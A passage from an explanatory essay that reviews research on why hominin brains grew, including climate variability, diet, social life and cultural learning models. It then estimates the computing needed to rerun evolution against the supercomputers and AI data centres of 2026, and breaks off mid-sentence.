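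Brains were also larger in places with less plant growth, but only in Mid-Pleistocene *Homo*. Plant growth explained about 15% of the variation in their brain size and improved the model's fit in 62% of the repetitions. Will and colleagues suggest that hunting, rather than hunger itself, favoured larger brains. Unproductive regions tend to be open grassland with herds of large animals, and hunting these may have rewarded planning and cooperation.

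Will and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 artificial sets of fossils with a known effect built in. It usually detected medium and strong effects of average climate on brain size, but seldom detected effects of long-term variability, even strong ones. Their failure to find that variable temperatures favoured larger brains is therefore weak evidence against the idea. Their positive finding about rainfall is also less secure, because when a test rarely detects real effects, more of its positive results are flukes or exaggerations. They tried ten climate variables, so one fluke would not be very surprising.

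The comparison by Will and colleagues counts against the simple claim that brains grew most where the climate varied most, at least in the last million years, but it doesn't quite test variability selection. Potts expected flexible hominins to spread, and Potts and colleagues say their flexibility would have been useful even in stable places. If so, the largest brains need not come from the least stable regions. The original hypothesis also mainly concerned the period before a million years ago, for which Will and colleagues thought the fossils and climate models were too poor to use.

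### Birds, chimpanzees and living with change

Living animals provide far more data. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, measured the brains of 1,217 bird species by filling museum skulls with lead shot. They used 15 years of satellite images to measure how much plant growth in each species' range varied between seasons and from year to year. Among birds that stay in one region all year, species in more variable places have larger brains for their body size. This held after allowing for diet, social life and how long the young take to develop.

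Most of the variation in brain size reflects body size, and variability accounts for only about 4% of it overall. The share is much higher in some groups, at 19% in woodpeckers and their relatives and 44% in owls.

Sayol and colleagues also asked whether larger brains came before or after the move to a variable habitat. They used the birds' family tree to reconstruct when lineages had moved between tropical and temperate regions and when they had begun or stopped migrating. They then compared models in which brain size afterwards changed at random with models in which selection moved it towards an optimal size that depended on where and how the birds lived. In the model that fitted best, the optimal size was larger for birds that live in temperate regions all year than for tropical birds, as we would expect if brains grew after the move.

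Sayol and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish whether birds evolved large brains before or after settling in temperate regions. Those regions would also be full of large-brained birds if only lineages that already had large brains had settled there. Both processes could have occurred, since harsh winters could keep out small-brained birds and favour larger brains among the birds that survive. In either case, a large brain seems to help birds live with change. But if the large brains came first, something else must have caused them to grow.

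Some birds cope with variable environments without large brains. Long-distance migrants avoid the winter and have smaller brains than birds that stay. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* reports that grouse also have small brains, although they live in such environments all year. Sayol and colleagues suggest that grouse and their relatives manage by using less energy and eating poor food that is always available, such as conifer needles. A harsh, changeable environment can therefore favour hardiness as well as intelligence.

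Chimpanzees show that variability can also change behaviour within a species. Kalan, Kulik and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental variability supports chimpanzee behavioural diversity*, recorded which of 31 behaviours, such as cracking nuts or fishing for algae, occurred in each of 144 wild communities. Communities tended to have more of these behaviours if they lived further from the forests that survived the ice ages. They probably also had more where rainfall was more seasonal, though the evidence for this was weaker. These chimpanzees all belong to one species, so a changing environment may often bring out flexibility that a brain already has, which is easier than making the brain larger.

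The bird and fossil findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of change. A bird can learn from the many seasons it lives through, but no hominin lived long enough to experience a 10,000-year shift in rainfall. Slow shifts can affect evolution by changing which populations survive, as Potts proposes, but they give an individual little to learn from unless they also make life less predictable from year to year. The bird evidence therefore supports Godfrey-Smith's general idea better than it supports variability selection.

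### Whether variability explains the whole trend

The archaeologists Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, argue that variability selection cannot explain why hominin brains kept growing for two million years. To show that such persistence is rare, they cite a survey by the palaeontologist Gene Hunt, in which steady change in one direction best described only 5% of 251 series of fossil measurements. They reason that if a problem stays equally difficult, brains should grow only until the harms of a further increase outweigh its benefits, so continued growth requires a problem that keeps getting harder.

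They doubt that an unstable climate was such a problem, because its swings have no overall direction. In Potts's scheme, periods of high and low variability alternate, but brain size did not rise and fall with them.

This objection is only partly right, because swings with no overall direction can still push a trait in one direction, as in the example of the specialist and flexible populations. The objection is stronger for the calm periods. Large brains would then have used energy unnecessarily and should have shrunk, but they seem to have stayed about the same size between 1.5 million and 700,000 years ago. Either something else must have kept large brains useful, or the calm periods must have been too short or too mild for brains to shrink.

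Ben-Dor and Barkai favour a rival explanation, in which hominins hunted the largest animals until they became scarce and then needed more skill to catch smaller ones. Their standard for a complete explanation suits this hypothesis, since in it the hunters' own success made hunting harder. They concede that Potts may never have meant to explain the whole trend. They also credit variability selection for relying on a cause that researchers can measure independently of the hominins, which is not true of many of its rivals.

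Two of their other objections do not depend on that standard. The first is that an unstable climate doesn't provide the extra energy a larger brain needs, so at best it explains why the brain was useful, not how hominins got that energy. The second is that every other African mammal lived through the same climate, and none developed anything like human intelligence. Around Olorgesailie, for example, about 85% of the mammal species changed between roughly 394,000 and 320,000 years ago. The largest grazers disappeared, and smaller animals that needed less water and ate a wider range of plants became more common.

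Potts answers that hominins responded differently because they already walked upright and ate many kinds of food. That may be true, but it makes instability only one of several conditions for brain growth. Adding climate swings to a simulated world might therefore only make the creatures hardier, like grouse, unless they already had some way to benefit from learning.

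## Food, social life and culture as rival causes of the large human brain

Other African mammals lived through the same unstable climates as hominins without evolving very large brains. Most explanations of the difference concern what hominins used their brains for, whether getting food, dealing with one another or learning what others already knew. Human intelligence may have been fairly easy to evolve if one of these demands was enough by itself, because many animals face them too, but much harder if it took several unusual conditions at once.

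### Three hypotheses

On the ecological hypothesis, large brains evolved because they help animals find and process food. For example, a fruit-eater benefits from remembering where each tree is and when it ripens. The best evidence comes from comparisons of living species. In 2017, DeCasien, Williams and Higham reported that diet predicts brain size in primates and that social life does not.

According to the social brain hypothesis, large brains evolved for dealing with members of the same species. An animal in a group benefits from knowing who is allied with whom, deceiving rivals and detecting their deceptions. Social competition could start an arms race because rivals, unlike fruit trees, can evolve to be cleverer in response.

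In the 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primate species with a relatively large neocortex live in larger groups. He found no link between relative neocortex size and how much fruit a species eats or how large its range is. According to Stout (2018), this persuaded many sceptics that social life was almost the only cause of brain growth in primates.

The cultural hypothesis combines the other two. It holds that large brains evolved to acquire and store useful knowledge that others had already worked out, much of it about food and tools. Primate species in which observers have recorded more learning from others tend to have larger brains. The correlation is 0.69, or 0.36 after allowing for shared ancestry. The hypothesis also fits the earlier finding that young children outdo chimpanzees at learning from others, but not at tasks about space or quantities.

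### What comparisons of species can show

Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, tested social and ecological explanations on 83 species of primates and 85 of carnivores. Their method accounts for the family tree, since related species may have inherited similar brains from a common ancestor. They scored each set of predictors by how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for every extra variable. Lower scores are better, and a gap of more than 6 is strong evidence for the lower-scoring set.

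| Predictors of brain size, alongside body size | Score for primates | Score for carnivores |
|---|---|---|
| Best social model | −184.2 | −137.4 |
| Best ecological model | −190.8 | −138.8 |
| Best life-history model | −201.2 | −141.0 |
| Best combination | −208.5 | −140.5 |

In primates, the number of kinds of food a species eats predicted brain size better than any social measure. The best combination of predictors also included group size, but leaving it out worsened the score by less than 2. The best model of neocortex size included no social measures, although Dunbar had based his case on that region. The neocortex results did not fit the ecological hypothesis well either, because fruit-eaters and omnivores had smaller neocortices than leaf-eaters, contrary to earlier studies.

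Chambers and colleagues found no support for the social brain hypothesis in carnivores. Species with larger home ranges had a larger cerebellum, a region involved in movement and spatial memory, but this relationship was not significant in every version of the analysis. The number of offspring per year was the clearest predictor of whole-brain size, with larger-brained species having fewer offspring.

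In both groups, life history predicted brain size better than diet or social life did. Long pregnancies, late weaning and few offspring help an animal grow a large brain, but they don't explain why it would benefit from one.

Even a strong correlation across species would not show why hominin brains grew. Life in large groups might favour large brains, or brains that grew for another reason might make large groups possible. Rich food might allow both. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, add that the cause may differ between lineages. Human brain growth is effectively a single, extreme data point, so a rule that holds for most primates might not explain it.

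McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, compares explaining brain size to understanding racing cars. Working out from physics which combination of engine size, weight and shape performs best would be more useful than collecting statistics on how engine size varies with the other two. Brains and bodies also affect each other, so he recommends models that derive both from biological constraints.

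### The brain model

González-Forero and Gardner built such a model in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018). In 2024, González-Forero extended it to predict how brain size changes over evolutionary time, as well as the size it finally reaches.

The model contains only females, whose bodies consist of brain, reproductive and ordinary tissue. A kilogram of brain tissue needs 313 megajoules a year for maintenance, compared with 30 for a kilogram of ordinary tissue, so a 1.3 kg brain needs as much maintenance energy as about 14 kg of ordinary tissue. Females use the energy left after maintenance for growth, and their genes determine how they divide it among the three kinds of tissue at each age.

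The energy available to a female depends on her size and skill:

energy used per year = *K* × *e* × (body mass)^β

Here *K* and β are constants, and *e* is her efficiency at getting energy, which ranges from 0 to 1 and rises with skill. The brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills, and an adult's skill is proportional to the size of her brain. A larger brain therefore uses more energy but can also help her get more.

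Females use their skills on four kinds of challenge. The last two columns show the mixtures of these challenges that best reproduce the adult brain and body sizes of *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals.

| Challenge | Effect of a larger share on brain size | *Homo sapiens* | Neanderthals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological, such as foraging alone | Larger | 60% | 80% |
| Cooperative, such as foraging with a partner | Smaller | 30% | 20% |
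| Competition between individuals | Larger or smaller, depending on the returns to learning | 0% | 0% |
| Competition between groups, with one pair against another | Usually smaller, but larger relative to the body | 10% | 0% |

With the *Homo sapiens* mixture, the 2018 model predicted a brain of 1.28 kg, close to the observed female average of 1.31 kg. Neanderthals evolve larger brains in the model because they solve more problems alone. Cooperation makes brains smaller because a female can rely on her partner's skill instead of acquiring her own.

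The arms race that many supporters of the social brain hypothesis expect does not produce human brains here. As rivals become more skilled, energy becomes harder to get, leaving less for growth. Competition between individuals can produce large brains, but only in bodies smaller than ours. With more competition, females may stop investing in brains and bodies and reproduce early instead. Some mixtures of cooperation and group competition do start an arms race, but brain size then rises and falls in cycles or collapses.

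### Diminishing returns to learning

In this model, difficult foraging alone does not produce a human-sized brain. The benefit of each additional unit of skill must also shrink slowly. Suppose the first unit raises a forager's efficiency by 30 percentage points. If the second adds 25 and the third 20, growing a brain large enough to learn all three may be worthwhile, but if the second adds only 5 and the third 1, a small brain is better.

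González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could keep the returns high. A lone forager soon runs out of useful things to discover, but one who belongs to a knowledgeable group can keep learning from others. In the best-fitting versions of their model, returns fall quickly for *Homo erectus* and earlier species but slowly for *Homo heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. Stone tools suggest that knowledge began to build up over generations at roughly the time this slower fall appears. But no one in the model passes on knowledge, so culture is only one possible reason for the slower fall.

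### Large brains as a by-product

In the 2024 version of the model, selection never acts directly on brain size. Only a female's supply of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs, directly affects how many offspring she has. Larger brains evolve because the mutations that enlarge them also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life.

For each step of evolution, the change in average brain size is proportional to

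*C*₁*s*₁ + *C*₂*s*₂ + *C*₃*s*₃ + …

with one term for each age. Here *s* is the strength of selection for more follicles at that age, and *C* measures how far mutations that enlarge the brain also increase the number of follicles then. If every *C* were zero, brain size would not evolve. When brain growth begins, *C* is negative at young ages and slightly positive at older ones, and the positive values drive the growth. Ecology and the returns to learning matter because they change *C*.

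González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the large brain a spandrel, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's term for a by-product of selection on something else. The brain is still useful in the model, because females need it to get energy.

The conclusion is less radical than it sounds. As González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge, it follows necessarily from the assumptions that survival is constant and that fertility depends directly only on follicles. If cleverer females find more food and so have more children, most people would say that evolution is favouring cleverness. In the model, the same process counts as selection on fertility, with development linking fertility to the brain.

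González-Forero and Gómez-Robles support the by-product view by citing genetic research, including evidence that many of the same genes are active in the brain and the testis. This is weak support for their particular mechanism because, in the model, separate genes control the growth of the brain and the follicles, and the two become linked only through the way energy use affects development.

### Criticism of the model

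Constant survival is a strong assumption, because it means a clever female is no better than any other at avoiding predators or starvation. The model also leaves out males and sexual reproduction, fixes the size of a newborn's brain and keeps the mixture of challenges the same throughout life. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles defend these as simplifications for a first exploration and say later versions can relax them.

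The close match to adult sizes is also weaker evidence than it seems. Of the model's 26 parameters, 12 come directly from measurements. The researchers chose another three, which determine the mixture of challenges, to match only two numbers for each species, adult brain size and adult body size. With so much freedom, a good match is not very surprising. The model also roughly reproduces the length of human childhood and adolescence, which is a better test, but the researchers had adjusted several other parameters by hand to fit human growth.

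The model predicts the end points better than the evolution leading to them. By the paper's rough conversion to real time, *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its full brain size within about 1.1 million years of a *Homo habilis*-like ancestor, about half the time it took in the fossil record. The predicted brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before settling, probably because the model switches abruptly from one set of conditions to another.

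McElreath considered the 2018 version a better method than correlation but made three criticisms. The model left out cultural change, so any support for the cultural hypothesis was speculative. Some results depended on details such as the exact relationship between skill and reproductive success, and researchers have few measurements of how skill grows with age. The model also covered only humans, so it had no clear implications for intelligence in other species.

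The later papers accept much of this. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles agree that the model needs to represent culture explicitly. The 2024 paper lists parameters that can each greatly change the result, or even make the brain disappear, when altered alone. González-Forero also says his approach illustrates why human brain size could have evolved, but has not established why it did.

He disagrees more firmly with an earlier study's conclusion that selection on brain size itself must have driven its growth. That study assumed that selection on other traits was irrelevant, whereas he simulated the growth first and then checked which traits were under selection. Another objection to his account is that an organ that is so useful and needs so much energy is unlikely to be a by-product. Critics had raised the same objection when Barbara Finlay and colleagues proposed the by-product idea on other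 grounds. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles reply that the model contains a counterexample. The counterexample shows that the objection doesn't hold in every case, but not that real human brains evolved this way.

### Conflict between groups

*Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015) presents a model in which social conflict plays a more positive role. Group members share rewards equally, but each bears the burden of their own effort and so is tempted to let the others do the work. If all *n* members make the same effort *x*, the group's effective effort is *n*^α × *x*, where α is their ability to collaborate. In a group of eight, the effective effort equals about 2.3 individual efforts when α = 0.4 and eight when α = 1.

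This ability seldom evolves when groups work against nature, because it has little value unless members are already working hard. It evolves under a much wider range of conditions when groups compete with each other, because even a small advantage over neighbouring groups is useful. Groups can then use it for hunting and other work.

This seems to contradict the brain model, in which competition between groups usually makes brains smaller. But Gavrilets does not calculate brain size or energy use, and the brain model does not include a separate ability to collaborate that could evolve. Conflict could have made hominins better at working together without being the main reason their brains grew.

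### How knowledge, brains and groups reinforce each other

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) explicitly modelled learning from others. They simulated 50 groups, each starting with 10 members, for 200,000 generations, or about five to six million years. Each individual's brain size limits how much useful knowledge it can hold. Larger brains increase the risk of death, and knowledge reduces it. Without any knowledge, an individual with a brain of size 50 would have a 25% risk of dying before reproducing, and a brain of size 100 would make death certain.

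Individuals can work things out for themselves or copy others. Under the right conditions, a feedback loop begins:

1. Larger brains allow individuals to discover and store more knowledge.
2. Knowledge improves survival, which offsets the cost of a larger brain, and allows the same area to support a larger group.
3. A larger group contains more knowledge and more people worth copying, so selection favours learning from others and a longer period of youth in which to do it.
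4. Knowledge builds up over generations beyond what anyone could discover alone, and selection favours still larger brains to hold it.

The loop depends on accurate copying. If each generation learned 85% of what the previous one knew and added nothing, only about 20% of the knowledge would remain after ten generations. With 99% accuracy, about 90% would remain. In the simulations, learners can offset these losses by copying the most knowledgeable people and occasionally improving on what they learn. Even so, when individuals began by learning alone, knowledge built up only if copying was almost perfect. When they began by copying one another, accuracy above about 85% was enough under many conditions.

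Three other conditions helped:

- **Inventive ancestors.** Copying is useless when nobody knows anything, so individual learners must first build up some knowledge. But if they learn too well alone, they have little reason to copy.
- **A rewarding environment.** Knowledge has to improve survival enough to offset the cost of a larger brain.
- **Mild competition to reproduce.** If only the most knowledgeable have offspring, the population loses the variation from which good copiers could evolve. If knowledge makes no difference to who reproduces, selection is too weak.

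The simulations also suggest another explanation for Dunbar's result. The correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72 among simulated species that relied mainly on copying and 0.42 among those that relied mainly on individual learning. In real primates it is between about 0.48 and 0.61. Nothing in the model requires a large brain for managing relationships, so the correlation can arise even if the social brain hypothesis is false. Muthukrishna and colleagues think reliance on social learning may also explain why the correlation appears in primates but not in carnivores, which learn less from each other.

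The two models are broadly compatible. Muthukrishna and colleagues compare the rewarding environment in their model with the large ecological share in the brain model's mixture for *Homo sapiens*, and their mild competition with that mixture's absence of individual competition. Their model could also explain why returns diminish slowly, which the brain model does not, but nobody has yet combined the two.

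### One cause or several

Many animals forage, compete and live in groups without evolving human-sized brains. Any theory that relies on a single common cause would have to explain why. Both models avoid this problem by requiring a combination of conditions. The history of the lineage also matters. With the *Homo sapiens* mixture of challenges, the brain model produces human-sized brains from ancestors with large bodies, but no brain at all from another starting point.

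A combination can be unusual without being a hard step. Suppose four conditions are necessary, and each occurs independently in one in ten lineages of clever animals. All four would occur together in one lineage in 10,000, so a planet that produced 10,000 such lineages could expect one with all four. If each condition occurred in only one lineage in a hundred, all four would occur together in one lineage in 100 million, and only about one such planet in 10,000 would produce a lineage with all four.

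The conditions are probably not independent. Muthukrishna and colleagues held copying accuracy fixed in each simulation, but they suspect that evolution would increase it. If so, a lineage might need only modest accuracy at the start, and the conditions would occur together more often than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests.

Nobody knows how common these conditions are in nature, and the models do not provide an estimate. The proportion of simulated species that accumulate culture depends on which parameter values the researchers chose to try. Researchers also fitted the brain model to a lineage they already knew had evolved large brains, so they could have found conditions that work whether such conditions are common or extraordinarily rare.

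After their ancestors separated from ours, Neanderthals' brains grew from about 1,240 cubic centimetres 400,000 years ago to between 1,600 and 1,700 in some individuals less than 100,000 years ago. Large increases therefore seem to have happened more than once within *Homo*. But both lineages may have inherited the necessary conditions from their common ancestor, so this is weak evidence of how often those conditions arise.

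Researchers should now be able to compare the hypotheses better, because a run of the brain model takes about four minutes instead of about three days. They could test many versions against the same fossils, including versions that model culture explicitly. This might identify the most likely cause of brain growth in hominins. To estimate how often that cause occurs, they would also need to know how many other lineages faced the same conditions and whether their brains grew too.

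## The computing needed to repeat evolution

If engineers could simulate the evolution of nervous systems until selection produced intelligence, they would not need to know what enlarged the hominin brain. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2012 how much computing this would take, and Ajeya Cotra made a related estimate for her 2020 forecast. Both estimates are far beyond the capacity of any existing computer.

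The two estimates use different units. FLOPS measures a computer's speed in operations per second, while FLOP counts the total number of operations. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so a machine that runs at 10¹⁸ FLOPS for a year performs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom began their estimate with the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. This leaves out most of the organisms that evolved. The world contains 4–6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells, but only about 10¹⁹ insects.

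Testing the candidates in an evolutionary search usually takes much more computing than producing them. To test a brain properly, a simulation would probably have to let it develop, learn and act. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted the neurons, rather than the animals, that engineers would have to simulate.

A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons and a honeybee almost a million, but most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If every insect had as many as a fruit fly, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Humans hardly affect the total. Before farming, there were fewer than ten million people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, so together they had less than one ten-millionth of all neurons.

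To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life:

speed needed = 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × FLOPS per neuron

The last term depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Work done in the year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model of whole groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹–3 × 10⁴² |
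| Extremely simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic, with each neuron divided into many parts | 10⁹–10¹⁰ | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰–4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating evolution would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end is right, but the lower end should be 10³⁴. The figure would be 10³¹ only if simulating each neuron took one operation every thousand seconds, a thousandth of what the least demanding model they mention requires.

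The corrected figure of 10³⁴ FLOPS better fits their conclusion that even another century of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer hardware, would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would make the fastest machine about 10¹⁵ times faster, bringing it to 10³¹ FLOPS. That would just reach the lower end of their range, but it would be a thousand times too slow for the corrected figure.

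### How much engineers could save

Natural selection is a wasteful way to look for intelligence, because it was never looking for it. Shulman and Bostrom list several inefficiencies that engineers could avoid:

- Animals pay for intelligence with energy and slower growth, so selection often works against it.
- In very dangerous places, animals die before learning has time to pay off.
- When selection for intelligence is weak, useful changes spread slowly, and this delays later changes that build on them.
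- Populations get stuck at local peaks. Engineers could notice this and make the search explore more widely, or set a smoother series of increasingly difficult tests.
- Much of selection acts on unrelated traits, such as immune systems that are in an arms race with parasites.
- The same lethal mutations keep occurring, and evolution can't use what one mutation did to predict the effect of a similar one.

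Engineers might also be able to judge a candidate from a short test, instead of simulating its brain for a whole lifetime.

Shulman and Bostrom say they have no good basis for estimating the total saving, which for all they know could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. These savings would reduce the requirement from 10³⁴ FLOPS to 10²⁹, 10²⁴ or 10⁹. A machine with 10²⁹ FLOPS is still far out of reach, while an ordinary laptop exceeds 10⁹. The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the saving, which nobody has measured.

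A saving of 25 orders of magnitude seems optimistic. If only a thousandth of all selection acted on intelligence, cutting out the rest would save three orders of magnitude. Engineers would need more than eight separate savings of that size, and several items on the list overlap. The combination that needs the least computing is also hard to believe, because researchers have run evolutionary searches for decades on machines much faster than 10⁹ FLOPS.

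### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra did not propose to simulate the history of life. Her evolution anchor is the amount of computation that training would take if engineers' designs and methods were about as efficient as natural selection. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation, which has three steps:

1. There are about 10²¹ nematodes (tiny worms) alive at a time. If each brain performs about 10,000 FLOPS, together they perform 10²⁵ FLOPS.
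2. The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds.
3. Multiplying the two gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra chose nematodes because she thought our average ancestor since the first neurons was probably tiny. Today's roughly seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOPS each, perform almost as much computation as all the nematodes, but for most of evolutionary history there were far fewer people or none.

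The result is close to the 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP for the model in the table above that needs the least computation, but this is partly a coincidence. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about a thirtieth as many neurons in total as Shulman and Bostrom's animals. Her 10,000 FLOPS per worm is about 33 FLOPS per neuron, which roughly makes up the difference. The more detailed models in the table give much higher totals because they include the electrical behaviour of each cell, while Cotra tried to count only the useful computation that brains perform.

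Cotra also expected the computing requirement to fall as algorithms improve, halving every two years until it was about 100,000 times smaller than in 2020.

Most of the 10⁴¹ FLOP would go to simulating evolution's long early stages. Simulating ten million people at 10¹⁵ FLOPS each for the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees would take only 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Nobody has a working copy of an ape's brain, but an engineer who did could repeat this last stage with about 50,000 times less computing than the full 10⁴¹ FLOP.

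### The cost of simulating the surroundings

Sempere objects that the anchor includes the computing needed to simulate neurons but not the world around them. A simulation needs both, because an animal's neurons respond to what it sees and touches. He compares this to training AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, where the computer had to keep track of the board as well as run the model.

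He did not know how large the error was. At the low end, he estimated that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS. For the high end, a simulation of the whole Earth, he pointed to a £1.2 billion supercomputer of 60 petaFLOPS (6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS) that would model only the atmosphere.

Neither example would add much to the anchor if one copy were enough. Running one Minecraft world for 10¹⁶ seconds takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running the weather computer for as long takes 6 × 10³². Both are far less than the 10⁴¹ FLOP needed for the brains. But one Minecraft world couldn't hold 10²¹ worms, and a weather model treats large blocks of air as uniform. If every worm had its own Minecraft world, the worlds would need 50 million times as much computing as the brains, raising the total to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The worlds and the brains would need the same amount of computing if 50 million worms shared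 each world.

One estimate for simulating the whole Earth, based on thermodynamics, is 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Another, for a simulation that follows individual molecules, is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The size of the correction therefore depends on how detailed the simulated environment must be, and Shulman and Bostrom think a simple one might be enough.

Misha Yagudin, who reviewed Sempere's post, suggested a way to judge the error. An extra 10% of computing would be well within the anchor's precision, a factor of ten would make it a mistake, and a factor of 10¹⁰ would be a disaster. Yagudin also questioned whether Cotra meant to include the computing needed to simulate evolution at all. If the anchor is only a guess about how efficient engineers' training methods are, leaving out the surroundings is less of an error. The omission matters more to people like Sempere, who found the anchor convincing because he believed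 that literally rerunning evolution would probably produce intelligence.

Engineers could avoid simulating an environment by giving the evolving brains robot bodies in the real world. Shulman and Bostrom reject this because evolution would have to run in real time, and important steps might take millions of years. The robots would also have to survive and reproduce in the wild.

### The computers of 2026

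The fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list is LineShine in Shenzhen, China, which ran at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS in the list's standard test, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It was still first in November, when all 500 machines together reached 19.57 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

AI data centres are much larger. The research institute Epoch AI measures them by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. In August, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site, had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. By November, the biggest known AI data centres together had the equivalent of 15.8 million, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives the speed of one H100 as 1.979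 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS.

| Computers | Speed (FLOPS) | Work in a year (FLOP) | Years to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| All 500 listed supercomputers | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Colossus 2 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 7 × 10²⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Biggest known AI data centres combined | 3.1 × 10²² | 10³⁰ | 10¹¹ |

The figures for supercomputers and data centres are not strictly comparable, because the supercomputer figures are measured speeds for arithmetic with 64-bit numbers, while the data centre figures are theoretical maximums with 8-bit numbers, which chips process much faster. Even at its theoretical maximum speed, all the hardware in the bottom row would need about a hundred billion years to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP, and it is about 300 billion times too slow for Shulman and Bostrom's corrected lower end of 10³⁴ FLOPS.

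Actual training runs use less computing than such hardware could perform in a year. The largest that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, the largest models of 2026 probably took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the anchor is almost 80 trillion times larger than that. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, not the experiments that make up much of the work behind a model, as its article *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains. Evolution's total, by contrast, includes every lineage that died out. Adding the experiments would narrow the gap only slightly, since the biggest known data centres could together perform only 10³⁰ FLOP in a year.

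The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a single run would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 20 years, much sooner than Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions about hardware would suggest. But much of the growth has come from building more and larger data centres, which cannot go on at that rate for 20 years. At the efficiency of the computers at Colossus 2, which draw 946 megawatts, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in nearly 8,000 years. Repeating evolution would therefore require far more efficient chips or search methods.

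### A limit on one method

The evolution anchor was always meant as an upper limit on the computing needed. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method, but still finds it useful for setting bounds on when AI might arrive. Other methods could need far less computing than evolution did, because engineers can use techniques that natural selection lacked, such as calculating a correction for every parameter at once or learning from human writing. That nobody has enough computing to repeat evolution is therefore not evidence that AI is infeasible.

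Erdil pointed out that engineers must also multiply the limit by the average number of planets needed for one success. If that number is a million, the limit rises from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. A million attempts would still have only about a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and raising that chance to 95% would take about three million attempts.

Engineers might do better than those odds if they could see which populations were stuck and intervene. But if Hard Intelligence is true and the difficulty lies in evolving brains, the number of planets is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and the total is 10¹⁰⁴¹ FLOP. Cutting this by 25 orders of magnitude would still leave 10¹⁰¹⁶ FLOP.

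## Whether a training environment must resemble nature

The amount of computing a simulated world needs depends on how closely it must copy nature. Engineers who use other training methods face the same uncertainty, because any system needs something to train on.

### The case for an abstract environment

An abstract environment consists of formal rules or simple games and does not imitate the physical world. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of programs that prove theorems or compete in simple game tournaments. They imagine a sceptic who insists that general intelligence could evolve only in a close copy of the world our ancestors lived in. The most extreme sceptic would require the physics to be accurate at microscopic scales, which no computer could simulate.

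They answer that a copy of nature is unlikely to be the best environment for producing intelligence. Natural selection rewarded very fast instincts and excellent eyesight as well as reasoning. Engineers who want abstract reasoning and general problem-solving could build an environment that rewards those abilities in particular.

This answers the extreme sceptic well, but it supports very simple environments less strongly. An environment could leave out most of nature and still need other minds, objects to handle or a huge variety of problems. Rewarding reasoning also requires a test that a system can't pass in an easier way.

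Shulman and Bostrom credit Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, with the idea of selecting for intelligence through a smooth series of pure intelligence tests. Legg discussed it in his doctoral thesis. According to USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the university's notice of his thesis defence, the thesis was about AIXI, a theoretical model of optimal intelligence. Legg and his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had already proposed a definition of intelligence that does not refer to nature at all. It scores a system by adding up, over every environment that a computer could generate,

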